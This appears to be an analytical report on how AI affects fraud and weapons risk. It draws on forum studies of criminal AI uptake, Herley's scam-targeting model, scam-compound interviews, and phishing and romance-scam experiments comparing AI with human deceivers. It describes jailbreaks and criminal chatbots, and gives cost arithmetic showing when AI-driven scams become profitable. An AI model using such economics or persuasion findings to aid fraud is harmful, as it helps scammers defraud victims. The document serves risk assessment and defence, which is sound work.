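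The estimate that a chatbot would raise the hypothetical fraud team's monthly takings from $50,000 to $165,000 assumed that the team could move all the money. If it can move the money from only 12 of its 30 victims, it takes $66,000, so the chatbot adds $16,000 a month instead of $115,000.

A weapons attempt differs from fraud because the attacker needs to succeed only once, but must succeed at every step. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With invented chances of 90% for planning, 50% for materials, 2% for laboratory work and 10% for release, the attempt succeeds 0.09% of the time. Perfect planning would raise that only to 0.1%, while raising the laboratory figure from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten. But doubling the chance at release would also double the overall chance, even though release isn't the hardest step. The bottleneck argument is therefore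 weaker here than for fraud, because help with any hard step matters, even though help with an easy one still changes little.

### Getting the money out

For fraud, the classic version of the argument is about stolen bank passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that American banks refund consumers for transfers they did not authorise. If a thief with a password could easily send money out of an account in a way nobody could trace or reverse, any dishonest customer could do the same with their own money, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can't afford to allow that, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.

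Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it by a method that banks can't reverse. Many mules think they have found a real job working from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the remaining $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has then lost $8,100, the same amount the thief has gained.

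Each mule usually lasts for one transfer, so thieves need many of them. One network of infected computers was collecting banking passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year, and using them all would have taken about as many mules. Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate from the technology company Cisco that stolen logins might outnumber the available mules by 10,000 to one. They also note that sellers were asking at most about 5% of an account's balance for its login, which makes little sense if they could easily have emptied the account themselves. An earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, also concluded that recruiting mules appeared to be the bottleneck.

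According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which don't get the same refunds. That is a good objection to the claim that mules bear the losses, but it doesn't show that cash-out is easy. Florêncio and Herley cite a $2 million theft from one business in which the bank recovered $1.8 million.

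A more serious problem is that many of today's frauds don't involve a stolen password. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim is persuaded to send an irreversible payment, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to move the money as a password thief would. Better persuasion could therefore ease the bottleneck. Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, and a chatbot that can pose as a girlfriend could presumably recruit them by posing as an employer.

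Cryptocurrency has also made cash-out easier since 2011. No bank can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so a scammer who persuades a victim to pay in Bitcoin doesn't need mules to get around reversals. The scammer still has to turn the Bitcoin into ordinary money, often through an exchange that checks customers' identities, and investigators can follow the payments in the public record of transactions.

Some evidence suggests that criminals still find laundering and cashing out difficult. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Posts in the community for laundering and cash-out drew a median of four comments, compared with two or three in the others. Sundriyal and colleagues think this is because the work is complicated and people need help with it. The topic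 may also draw more comments because it is relevant to everyone on a fraud forum.

### How far criminals have taken up AI

If AI had made the narrow steps much easier, criminals would probably be discussing it. Sundriyal and colleagues searched the same communities for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", and found 1,102 posts and comments that used at least one, or 0.3% of the total. About 62% were in the hacking community. Only eight were in the two communities devoted to exploiting banks and to cash-out, compared with about 52 expected at the overall rate. Interest is growing, since mentions across the nine communities rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards. But mentions are a crude measure of use, because someone who gets a chatbot to tidy up a phishing email has no reason to announce it.

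For the largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them. They found that AI had done little to help beginners become cybercriminals. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, and coding was not what held most criminal businesses back. AI did save some time for people who could already program.

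AI had made more difference where criminals already relied on automation, such as social media bots, spam websites that earn advertising money, and some romance scams. One seller of fake sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a false face. But Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to cash out or run criminal servers. When they extended the study to July 2026, they found many more forum members using Anthropic's Claude for coding. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

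Hughes and colleagues found that, from late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. They conclude that this friction helps to stop criminals from using AI at scale, which challenges sceptics who think that safeguards make little difference. If they are right, safeguards are partly responsible for the low uptake, so low uptake would be a poor reason to relax them.

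In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied the market for chatbots made for crime. They found 212 in 2023, of which 14 were commercial services and the rest were projects on public platforms. The best-known service, WormGPT, took only about $28,000 in two months despite heavy press coverage. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two of its competitors but never received access to any. They also showed a mixture of emails to 83 people, who recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by criminal chatbots but only 69% of older ones written without AI. That result is out of date because the chatbots ran on models from 2023 or earlier.

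Two years later the market still looked immature. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined 163 conversations on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025. Forum members discussed 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added. Dupont and colleagues judged criminals to be still at the "experimental curiosity stage".

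The security company Sophos, by contrast, found that AI hacking kits had become increasingly common on underground markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*. Both findings can be true, because kits can be advertised without being bought. Florêncio and Herley gave the same warning about stolen passwords, which were widely offered for sale even though no published study had observed anyone buying one.

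All these studies depend on what criminals choose to write where researchers can see it. Hughes and colleagues covered forums that anyone can join, and suspect that more professional groups commit most AI-assisted fraud against companies. Dupont and colleagues included some invitation-only forums, but their data end in July 2025. Neither study reveals much about the scam compounds of South-East Asia, where Gressel and colleagues' insiders described routine use of ChatGPT. The forum evidence is therefore fairly good for small-time cybercriminals but weak for the organisations that run the largest scams.

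### When AI takes over a whole step

Some sellers are offering more than the AI assistant sceptics usually picture, which makes one worker a little better at one task. In May 2025, one forum member advertised an AI caller that would phone victims in several languages, talk like a real person, and ask for a banking passcode or transfer the victim to a call centre. Another member was building a similar tool and planned to give it away. Dupont and colleagues quote both but did not test whether either tool worked.

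Automating persuasion could increase fraud even where cash-out is the bottleneck, because the gang can reassign the staff it frees up. Suppose eight members of a ten-person gang chat with victims and two recruit mules, and each recruiter finds enough mules for 10 frauds a month. The gang completes 20 frauds a month. If software replaces six of the chatters and they become recruiters, the gang has enough mules for 80 frauds a month, provided that the software and the two remaining chatters can supply enough victims. In practice, additional mules would be harder to find, so the gain would be smaller. The bottleneck argument is strongest where extra money and staff can't increase capacity at the bottleneck.

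Different gangs also lack different things. A gang with reliable mules but no fluent English speakers needs help with persuasion, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions a forum user who was exploring AI as a way around language barriers. Gangs may already be able to hire for whatever they lack, and criminals on Dread do specialise, with 71.6% of accounts active in only one of the six stages into which Sundriyal and colleagues divide fraud. But hiring costs money and means trusting other criminals, so a cheap chatbot could still be an improvement.

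### What capability scores leave out

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities does not show that criminals will use the model, or that much harm will follow if they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that most cybersecurity tests measure only what a model can do. They want testers to also ask whether a tool would cut criminals' costs, let them attack more people at once, require little expertise and get past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts the tool and whether it lets them do something new.

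Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Chatbots seem to meet all the conditions for adoption, yet they saw no sign of a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release. One monitoring group recorded a sudden fall in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If phishing fell when free web addresses disappeared but didn't rise once chatbots could write the messages for free, then writing probably wasn't what limited it. The evidence runs only to 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt chatbots.

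Since 2013, thousands of papers have studied "adversarial examples", such as images altered very slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which criminals used the sophisticated versions to do real harm, and they treat this as a warning about research priorities. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

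This case is compatible with testing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want tests that include costs and realistic attackers, and Lukošiūtė later worked on the estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses.

### Laboratory skill

The most commonly proposed bottleneck for biological weapons is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. For example, bakers learn how elastic dough should feel by kneading it, not just by reading a recipe. Laboratory work requires many judgements like this, and published instructions sometimes fail until someone who has done the work comes to help.

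The standard example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, but its several attempts to attack people with biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It did produce a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By contrast, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army microbiologist with decades of laboratory experience, who died before he could stand trial. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that money and a scientific education are a poor substitute for the right experience.

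The implications of Aum's failure for AI are less clear. A chatbot would not have helped much if the cult failed because nobody had the necessary manual skill, but it might have helped a great deal if the cult failed because of mistakes that a competent adviser would have noticed.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made the fullest sceptical case. They describe an attack as a chain from intention to design to physical organism to release, and point out that chatbot studies had tested only the early part, finding information and making plans. Of the four studies they list, one did not compare chatbots with the internet. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit from chatbots. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not give full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded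 that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

That conclusion was a little too confident even in 2024. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and the one with 45 participants scored plans by group, so it had fewer than 45 results to compare. Four of the thirteen authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter regulation, although most of the others were at universities.

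Later research has answered part of the critique. Zhang found that novices with chatbots did about four times as well on computer-based biology tasks, so it is hard to argue that chatbots add nothing to a web search. Peppin and colleagues also complained that no study connected information to the later steps. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has begun to fill that gap, but its results were inconclusive. The barrier may also keep out fewer people than sceptics thought. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people had the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti later put the number of people able to engineer a dangerous virus at 89,000, though the two figures may not count quite the same people.

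Their central point, that information alone isn't enough, still stands. The main counterargument is that AI might also teach practical skills. Students learn much of their tacit skill by showing a supervisor what went wrong, and a novice can now show a chatbot a photograph. But the chatbot can't feel what the novice's hands are doing or correct a mistake that the novice doesn't notice or photograph. Laboratory automation could eventually remove some of the handwork.

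The barrier also doesn't apply equally to everyone. An experienced biologist who wanted to do harm would already have the tacit skill, but might lack something a chatbot can supply, such as knowledge of a neighbouring field. Total fraud losses depend on what thousands of gangs can do, so the obstacle facing a typical gang matters most. A weapons attack might take only one unusual person, so the fact that a typical novice would fail is less reassuring.

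## How AI changes the costs of a mass scam

A scammer has to decide which replies to answer, because most people who reply will never pay and the time spent on them is wasted. If a chatbot writes the answers, each wasted conversation costs much less, so scammers can pursue people they would once have ignored.

### The break-even point

A reply is worth pursuing when

*q* × *k* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the person pays, *k* is the share of the money the scammer keeps after cash-out, *L* is the victim's loss and *c* is the cost of the conversation.

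In a hypothetical scam, each victim loses $1,000 and the scammer keeps 70%, or $700. If each conversation costs $20 in labor, about 2.9% of the people the scammer talks to (20/700, or one in 35) must pay for the scammer to break even. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $0.20, the break-even rate falls to about 0.029%, or one in 3,500.

People in this example are no more gullible than before. If 5% of the people who reply would pay, the scam was already profitable and the chatbot just saves the scammer $19.80 per conversation. If only 1% would pay, the scammer was losing an average of $13 per conversation and now makes $6.80. Cheaper conversation therefore adds the most harm where a scam was previously not quite profitable.

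Some older crimes already relied on very low costs. In the podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, McKenzie mentions viruses that locked random computers and demanded $500. They could make money even if one victim in a thousand paid, because copying a virus costs practically nothing. That averages 50 cents per computer, too little to pay for even a minute or two of a skilled person's time. McKenzie worries that convincing people could become almost as cheap as copying a virus.

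Goregaokar, a software engineer, describes a scam that targets programmers with a fake company, several rounds of interviews and a confidentiality agreement. To sign the agreement, the applicant logs in through a page that steals their email password. The scammers can then read the victim's email for months and wait until there is a lot of money to steal. None of this requires AI, but it used to cost too much to try on an ordinary programmer.

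A chatbot that only does the talking leaves *k* unchanged, and the limits on cash-out still apply.

### Why scammers told implausible stories

The effort scammers waste on people who won't pay may explain why so many scam emails mentioned Nigeria. On one website that collected these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people already associated Nigeria with scams by then, so mentioning it seemed likely to make the emails less believable.

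Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that an implausible story helps the scammer. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to write. The scammer loses money on people who believe the story for a while and then back out. He can't tell in advance who is gullible, but most sensible people will delete a ridiculous email. A more plausible one would attract more replies and more victims, but the time spent on doubters would cost more than the extra victims paid.

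Herley puts this in a model where a fraction *d* of the population would pay if approached. Each payer brings a net gain of *G*, and each conversation with anyone else loses its cost, *C*. Approaching everybody is profitable if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the same break-even point in different symbols. *G* is what remains after paying for the conversation, so *G* + *C* equals *k* × *L*. In the invented scam, *G* is $680 and *C* is $20, so the break-even point is again 20/700.

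Scammers don't have to approach everybody, though. They can rank people by whatever clues they have and pursue only the most promising. A lower cut-off brings in more payers but also more people who waste their time. Profit is highest at the cut-off where pursuing one more percentage point of the non-payers would bring in this many more percentage points of the payers:

((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

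A scammer has to be choosier when payers are rarer or conversations cost more. In Herley's example, a payer brings in nine times the cost of a conversation, and a scammer shown one payer and one non-payer can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, the best strategy pursues just 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims by a factor of 24, because finding the remaining payers would cost too much.

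### What cheap conversation does to the doubters

Herley wrote ten years before ChatGPT, so applying the model to chatbots is an inference. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people would pay, that each payer is worth $200, and that the scammer is as good at spotting payers as the one in Herley's example. If the scammer chooses the best cut-off each time, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.20 has these effects:

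| | $20 per conversation | $0.20 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | 163 | about 6,480 |
| People who pay | 34 | about 99 |
| Total cost of conversations | $3,260 | about $1,300 |
| Profit | about $3,500 | about $18,500 |

The scammer holds 40 times as many conversations for less than half the money, and the number of victims nearly triples. When a conversation costs 20 cents, using a ridiculous opening story to avoid some of them is a mistake, because the story also drives away people worth $200 to the scammer.

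Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argued that human-run scams are limited more by the work of persuading people who reply than by the number of replies. They expected chatbots to catch more people, because far more would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than would believe a king wants to give them a billion dollars. Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw no surge in phishing up to 2024, but that is weak evidence against this prediction, which was mainly about long conversations.

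Cheaper conversations would also weaken some of the other protections in Herley's model, including variety among potential victims. If the 1% who would pay are split among 20 groups that each need a different approach, the share of payers worth pursuing falls from 34% to about 2%. If conversations cost a hundredth as much, the same calculation gives about 70%. Small groups, such as speakers of a less common language, would lose most of the protection they get from being small.

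Another protection is that a scammer may run out of money before finding a victim. At $20 an attempt, $10,000 pays for 500 attempts. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the scammer has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. At $0.20 an attempt, the same money pays for 50,000 attempts, which should yield about 50 victims. Cheap conversation may therefore help newcomers with little money more than it helps established gangs.

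Herley also proposed wasting scammers' time with decoys who look promising but never pay. Some volunteers already do this for fun. The tactic works much less well if each decoy costs the scammer only 20 cents.

### Inside the compounds

The best evidence on how scam gangs divide the work comes from an interview study by Gressel and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They spoke to 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

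They divide a romance-baiting scam into three stages:

1. In the "Hook", workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, and find out who is worth pursuing.
2. In the "Line", workers chat with the target every day for weeks or months, posing as a friend or romantic partner who happens to be good at investing.
3. In the "Sinker", senior staff move the target onto a fake investment platform, often allow a small withdrawal to build confidence, and then press for larger and larger sums.

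In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the last stage, as well as management, money laundering and technology. One division may not represent the whole industry, but other insiders also described low-level workers doing the chatting and senior staff taking the money.

Much of the chat follows a script. One Malaysian trafficking victim said that workers mostly copied and pasted prepared dialogue, though they were also trained to give the target "emotional value". Other parts of the business are cheap. A Chinese victim had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. The gangs' main expense is therefore probably workers, most of whom type messages.

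These gangs sort their targets much as Herley's model would predict, but with questions instead of absurd stories. Workers open with something ordinary, then ask about the target's age, job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team uses the answers to decide whether to continue, and drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because weeks of chat are expensive.

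From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 they interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to draft replies, translate, and make rough text sound like, for instance, an upper-class professional. Few described anything more automated, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once, and the researchers heard of no gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage. They recruited interviewees partly through charities and survivor networks, so the result doesn't mean that every compound uses AI.

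Commercial tools offer more automation than most of those insiders described. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates organised crime, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. One program, SCRM Champion, let users manage conversations on 15 platforms, send AI-written replies automatically and pass victims to other scammers. Another, KT Smart Translation, covered more than 100 languages and included a role-playing chatbot that users could give knowledge of a particular industry. C4ADS analysed what the software could do, so its findings don't show how often scammers used each feature.

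All the insiders agreed that senior specialists handle the final stage. It is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so gangs don't want to leave it to less skilled staff, let alone a chatbot. This sets a minimum cost for a scam. In the invented $1,000 scam, suppose that 5% of targets reach a senior scammer, whose time costs $50 per target, adding an average of $2.50 to every conversation. The chatbot then cuts the total from $22.50 to $2.70, and the required *q* from 3.2% to about 0.39%, an eightfold fall instead of the hundredfold fall in the simpler calculation.

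Cheap AI chat also changes when the gang needs to get rid of doubters. It can welcome almost everyone at the start, but it still has to drop the unpromising ones before they take up a senior scammer's time. Three weeks of chat should be a much better guide to whether someone will pay than their response to a single email.

### Captive workers or chatbots

The main reason to doubt that chatbots will soon replace workers is that insiders thought trafficked labour was still cheaper. A rough calculation suggests that this was plausible at the time. Workers commonly put in 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose that a captive worker sends 1,000 messages a day and costs the gang $10 a day in food, rent and guards. Each message then costs one cent. Rent needn't be a large part of the $10. Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) describes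 records showing that the managers of one compound charged tenants several thousand dollars a month. At $5,000 a month, a tenant with 50 workers would pay a little over $3 a day per worker.

For comparison, a later phishing study put the cost of having a language model check an email at 0.3 to 0.9 cents. Writing a convincing reply in a long relationship takes more work than checking an email. Gressel and colleagues' own chatbot read a summary of each previous day and the most recent messages before writing, and it made extra calls to a model for decisions such as whether to send an emoji. Each reply could easily have cost more than one cent.

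The costs are close enough that a moderate fall in model prices would make the chatbot cheaper. Gressel and colleagues said prices were falling in 2025. Their chatbot used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models, so a gang wouldn't need the newest and most expensive ones to match it. Schneier and Raghavan pointed out in 2023 that small open-weight models already ran on powerful laptops, so a gang doesn't have to pay a developer at all. Chatbots are therefore probably cheaper per message for many gangs by late 2026, but this estimate relies on invented labour costs and no insider has confirmed it.

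Even if it is right, compounds may not empty quickly. A gang that already holds 200 people saves little by leaving them idle. AI can also make captive workers cheaper, because a gang needs fewer supervisors if software watches the workers. C4ADS found that a program called CloudSeven took random screenshots of workers' desktops, used AI to write reports on their behaviour, and tracked the emotional tone of targets' responses.

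The cost of captive labour also depends on the police and the army. Myanmar's military raided the KK Park compound in October 2025 and said it had shut it down. Hiding hundreds of workers is much harder than moving a chatbot to another country, which a gang can do in an afternoon. Gressel and colleagues expect such pressure to push gangs towards automation. New gangs probably have the strongest reason to start with chatbots, since they have no compound to protect.

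### The accounts of a phishing campaign

Phishing offers a more exact comparison of human and AI costs, although it involves much less conversation. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the profit from emails tailored to each recipient. It assumes that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of people who click a link go on to lose money. The researchers found no credible estimate of that percentage for phishing, so they used the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn website visitors into customers.

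The calculation also subtracts what the scammer could have earned in an ordinary job, using either the average American wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25.

| | Human expert | AI alone | AI with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute | about 4½ minutes |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Hourly profit at the global wage | $1.20 | $98 | $40 |
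| Hourly profit at the American wage | −$31 | $66 | $7 |

Almost all of the difference comes from speed. In an hour, the human expert writes two emails and the AI user sends 60. People clicked on the expert's and the AI's emails at about the same rate, so each email brought in roughly $1.70 on average. Checking the AI's work reduces profit, because the small improvement isn't worth the time.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system costs $16,120, for about 260 hours of an engineer's work. At the global wage, a scammer would have to email about 9,900 people to earn that back, or about 46,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a payment. A small-time scammer might not want to build such a system but could perhaps buy one.

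The profit estimates for AI are probably too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. If every click needed five minutes of human work, the AI user's profit would fall from $98 an hour to about $25 at the global wage, and become a loss of about $7 an hour at the American wage. The AI user would still do far better financially than the human expert, but the job would appeal mainly to people in poorer countries.

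The comparison may also be unfair to human scammers. The experts' emails invited recipients to join a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields. A real scammer could send the same message to 30 people, which would bring the half-hour of writing down to one minute each, the same as for the AI. The saving from AI is therefore largest when every recipient needs a different message. Similarly, generic phishing loses money in the study's estimates only because the researchers counted 15 minutes of work for each email, whereas real spammers send one text to millions of people.

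Low costs also make scams harder to stop. On the study's figures, about 1.3% of recipients lose money. At the global wage, a human expert needs about 0.8% of recipients to fall for the scam to break even, while the AI needs about 0.06%. A filter that blocked nine in ten emails would make the expert's scam unprofitable but not the AI's. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of phishing emails, for less than a cent each. If every inbox had a filter that good and scammers didn't find a way around it, the AI's scam would be unprofitable too.

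### Which scams gain most

Cheaper conversations make it worthwhile to steal smaller amounts. If 1% of targets pay and the scammer keeps 70% of the money, a scammer who spends $20 on each conversation must take about $2,900 from each victim to break even. At $0.20 per conversation, that falls to about $29. But many low-value scams, such as mass emails about an undelivered parcel, never involved a conversation. They already cost close to nothing per person, so AI can't reduce their cost much.

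The evidence is strongest for AI helping gangs run scams in new languages, because they already use it routinely for this. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described targeting people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. OpenAI found Chinese-speaking users, probably in Cambodia, who had ChatGPT translate messages from supposed employers in businesses ranging from stock trading to scooter rental. A gang that once had to hire or traffic speakers of a language can now use the workers it has. Free translation software existed long before chatbots, so the uplift is only the improvement over that software. That improvement may still be large in romance scams, where one oddly translated sentence can give the scammer away.

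AI probably cuts costs most in scams that rely on long conversations, since these use the most labour, but here the evidence is mainly about what gangs could do. Someone who may lose $200,000 already justifies weeks of a worker's time, so a chatbot adds little to the profit from that person. The bigger change is that gangs could profit from targeting people with less money. Suppose that six weeks of daily chat costs $70 in labour per target and that 1% of targets pay. Leaving aside the senior scammer's time, the gang needs victims who will lose at least $10,000. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $7, the gang can target anyone with $1,000.

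## Whether AI deceives more people per attempt

A chatbot that makes scams cheaper does more harm if it also fools a larger share of the people it contacts. Researchers have tested whether it does by sending people phishing emails, befriending them, asking them for donations and phoning them. In one experiment the AI did about three times as well as the humans, and in another it did less than half as well. Much of the difference comes from which humans the researchers compared the AI with.

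### Phishing emails

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. A web search for each employee's email address found public information, such as a staff page, for about half of them. Language models used this information to write personalized emails to most of that half, for instance an invitation to a conference in their field. A researcher tailored emails by hand to another 100 people. The rest got a generic email, either a password-reset message written by a human or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

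| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails, which is the share of emails sent.)

The generic emails got about the same low click rate whoever wrote them. Tailoring made much more difference. Czybik and colleagues say it multiplied the click rate by 2.74. They divided the rate for all tailored emails, including the human's, by the rate for all generic ones. This overstates the effect of tailoring, because about 85% of the people who received a generic email had no public information online, and these people clicked less than colleagues who had some, perhaps because some of their accounts were inactive.

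A fairer baseline is the 547 people with public information about them who received a generic email. Of these, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Compared with this group, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.5.

The human's tailored emails did best by a wide margin. One senior researcher with phishing experience wrote them all, spending about five minutes researching each person and two writing the email. With only 99 recipients, the true click rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

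The AI was weak by current standards, though. The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware because the university wanted its employees' data kept private and because they were imitating a criminal who avoids commercial services. These models did worse with long profiles. Only 6.3% of the employees with the longest profiles clicked, about half the rate of the others. Those employees weren't noticeably warier of generic emails, so the problem was probably the tailoring, and the emails written for them did reuse slightly fewer details from their profiles. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so a stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap with the human.

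How much AI helps a phisher depends on what they would do without it. Someone who would have sent a generic email gets about 1.8 times as many clicks with AI. Someone who would have tailored each email by hand gets fewer than half as many clicks per email, but can write to thousands of people for about three cents each.

Heiding and colleagues, by contrast, found no gap between AI and human experts. 54% of people clicked on the experts' email, 54% on the AI's emails, 56% on AI emails that a human had checked, and 12% on a control email adapted from ordinary spam. With only 101 participants, each group had about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 clicks. In groups this small, the true click rate for either the AI or the experts could have been higher by as much as 27 percentage points. Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

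A more likely explanation is that the human experts did different jobs. In a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues explained that the experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The tie is therefore between AI emails tailored to each recipient and one good email by a human, whereas Czybik's researcher tailored every email.

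Heiding and colleagues also used much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and judged that the AI had collected accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets. Its task was easier than that of Czybik's models, because participants had already told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. Progress in the models probably explains part of the result too. According to Czybik and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Heiding's team with GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44% for AI emails and up to 79% for human ones.

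Recruitment explains why Heiding's click rates were so much higher overall, but not why the AI and the experts tied. Heiding's participants were mostly students who had signed up, for a $5 gift card, to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails. They had reason to open an email about a research opportunity and no particular reason to distrust it. Czybik's employees hadn't volunteered for anything. A week before the first emails, the university told them that phishing training was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. A criminal's click rate would probably fall somewhere between the two, and a real spam filter might stop some of the emails first. (In Czybik's study it probably wouldn't have stopped many. The university let the emails through on purpose, but its filter flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tried it.)

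Both studies measured clicks rather than losses, because neither team could ethically find out what would have happened next. A real phisher still needs the visitor to type in a password or card number, and may then have to get past a second login check or the bank. The AI's advantage might shrink at that stage. Suppose that 3% of the people who click on a generic email go on to lose money, but only 1.5% of those who click on a tailored one, because many of them were just curious about a conference. The tailored emails would then produce slightly fewer victims, despite getting 1.8 times as many clicks. Czybik's follow-up survey provides a hint of this, since people who received AI-tailored emails mostly put their click down to interest and said they had felt little pressure. But only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the survey.

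### A week of chat

A romance-baiting scam relies on trust built over weeks, unlike phishing, which needs only one careless moment. In the closest experiment to such a scam, Gressel and colleagues compared AI and human partners over seven days of text chat. Each participant talked to both partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

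About 10 of the 22 participants (46%) complied with the AI, and 4 (18%) complied with the human. Because everyone met both partners, the strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18. If three fewer people had complied with the AI, the difference would not have been statistically significant in either case.

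Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attributed to a lack of time or interest. Each participant talked to both the AI and a human, so each dropout left both at once. If the AI and the humans had talked to separate groups, losing almost a third of the participants could have seriously skewed the comparison, because bored people might have left one group and stayed in the other. Counting all ten as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13% without changing the ratio. The dropouts matter more for the absolute rates, because a real scammer also loses people who get bored and has no researcher asking them to chat for 15 minutes a day.

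The human partners are a bigger weakness. They were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal jobs. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that their partners probably did worse than a real gang would.

On the other hand, real scam workers often have dozens of conversations going at once, and the AI's advantage may have come from its attentiveness. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was almost addictive. The AI scored significantly higher than the humans for emotional trust, but its lead on reliability could have been due to chance. Reliability may matter at least as much as emotional trust when a scammer wants someone to invest their savings.

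The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and each had a different excuse for bringing it up. If people find productivity apps more useful, the AI had an easier request. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have removed this doubt.

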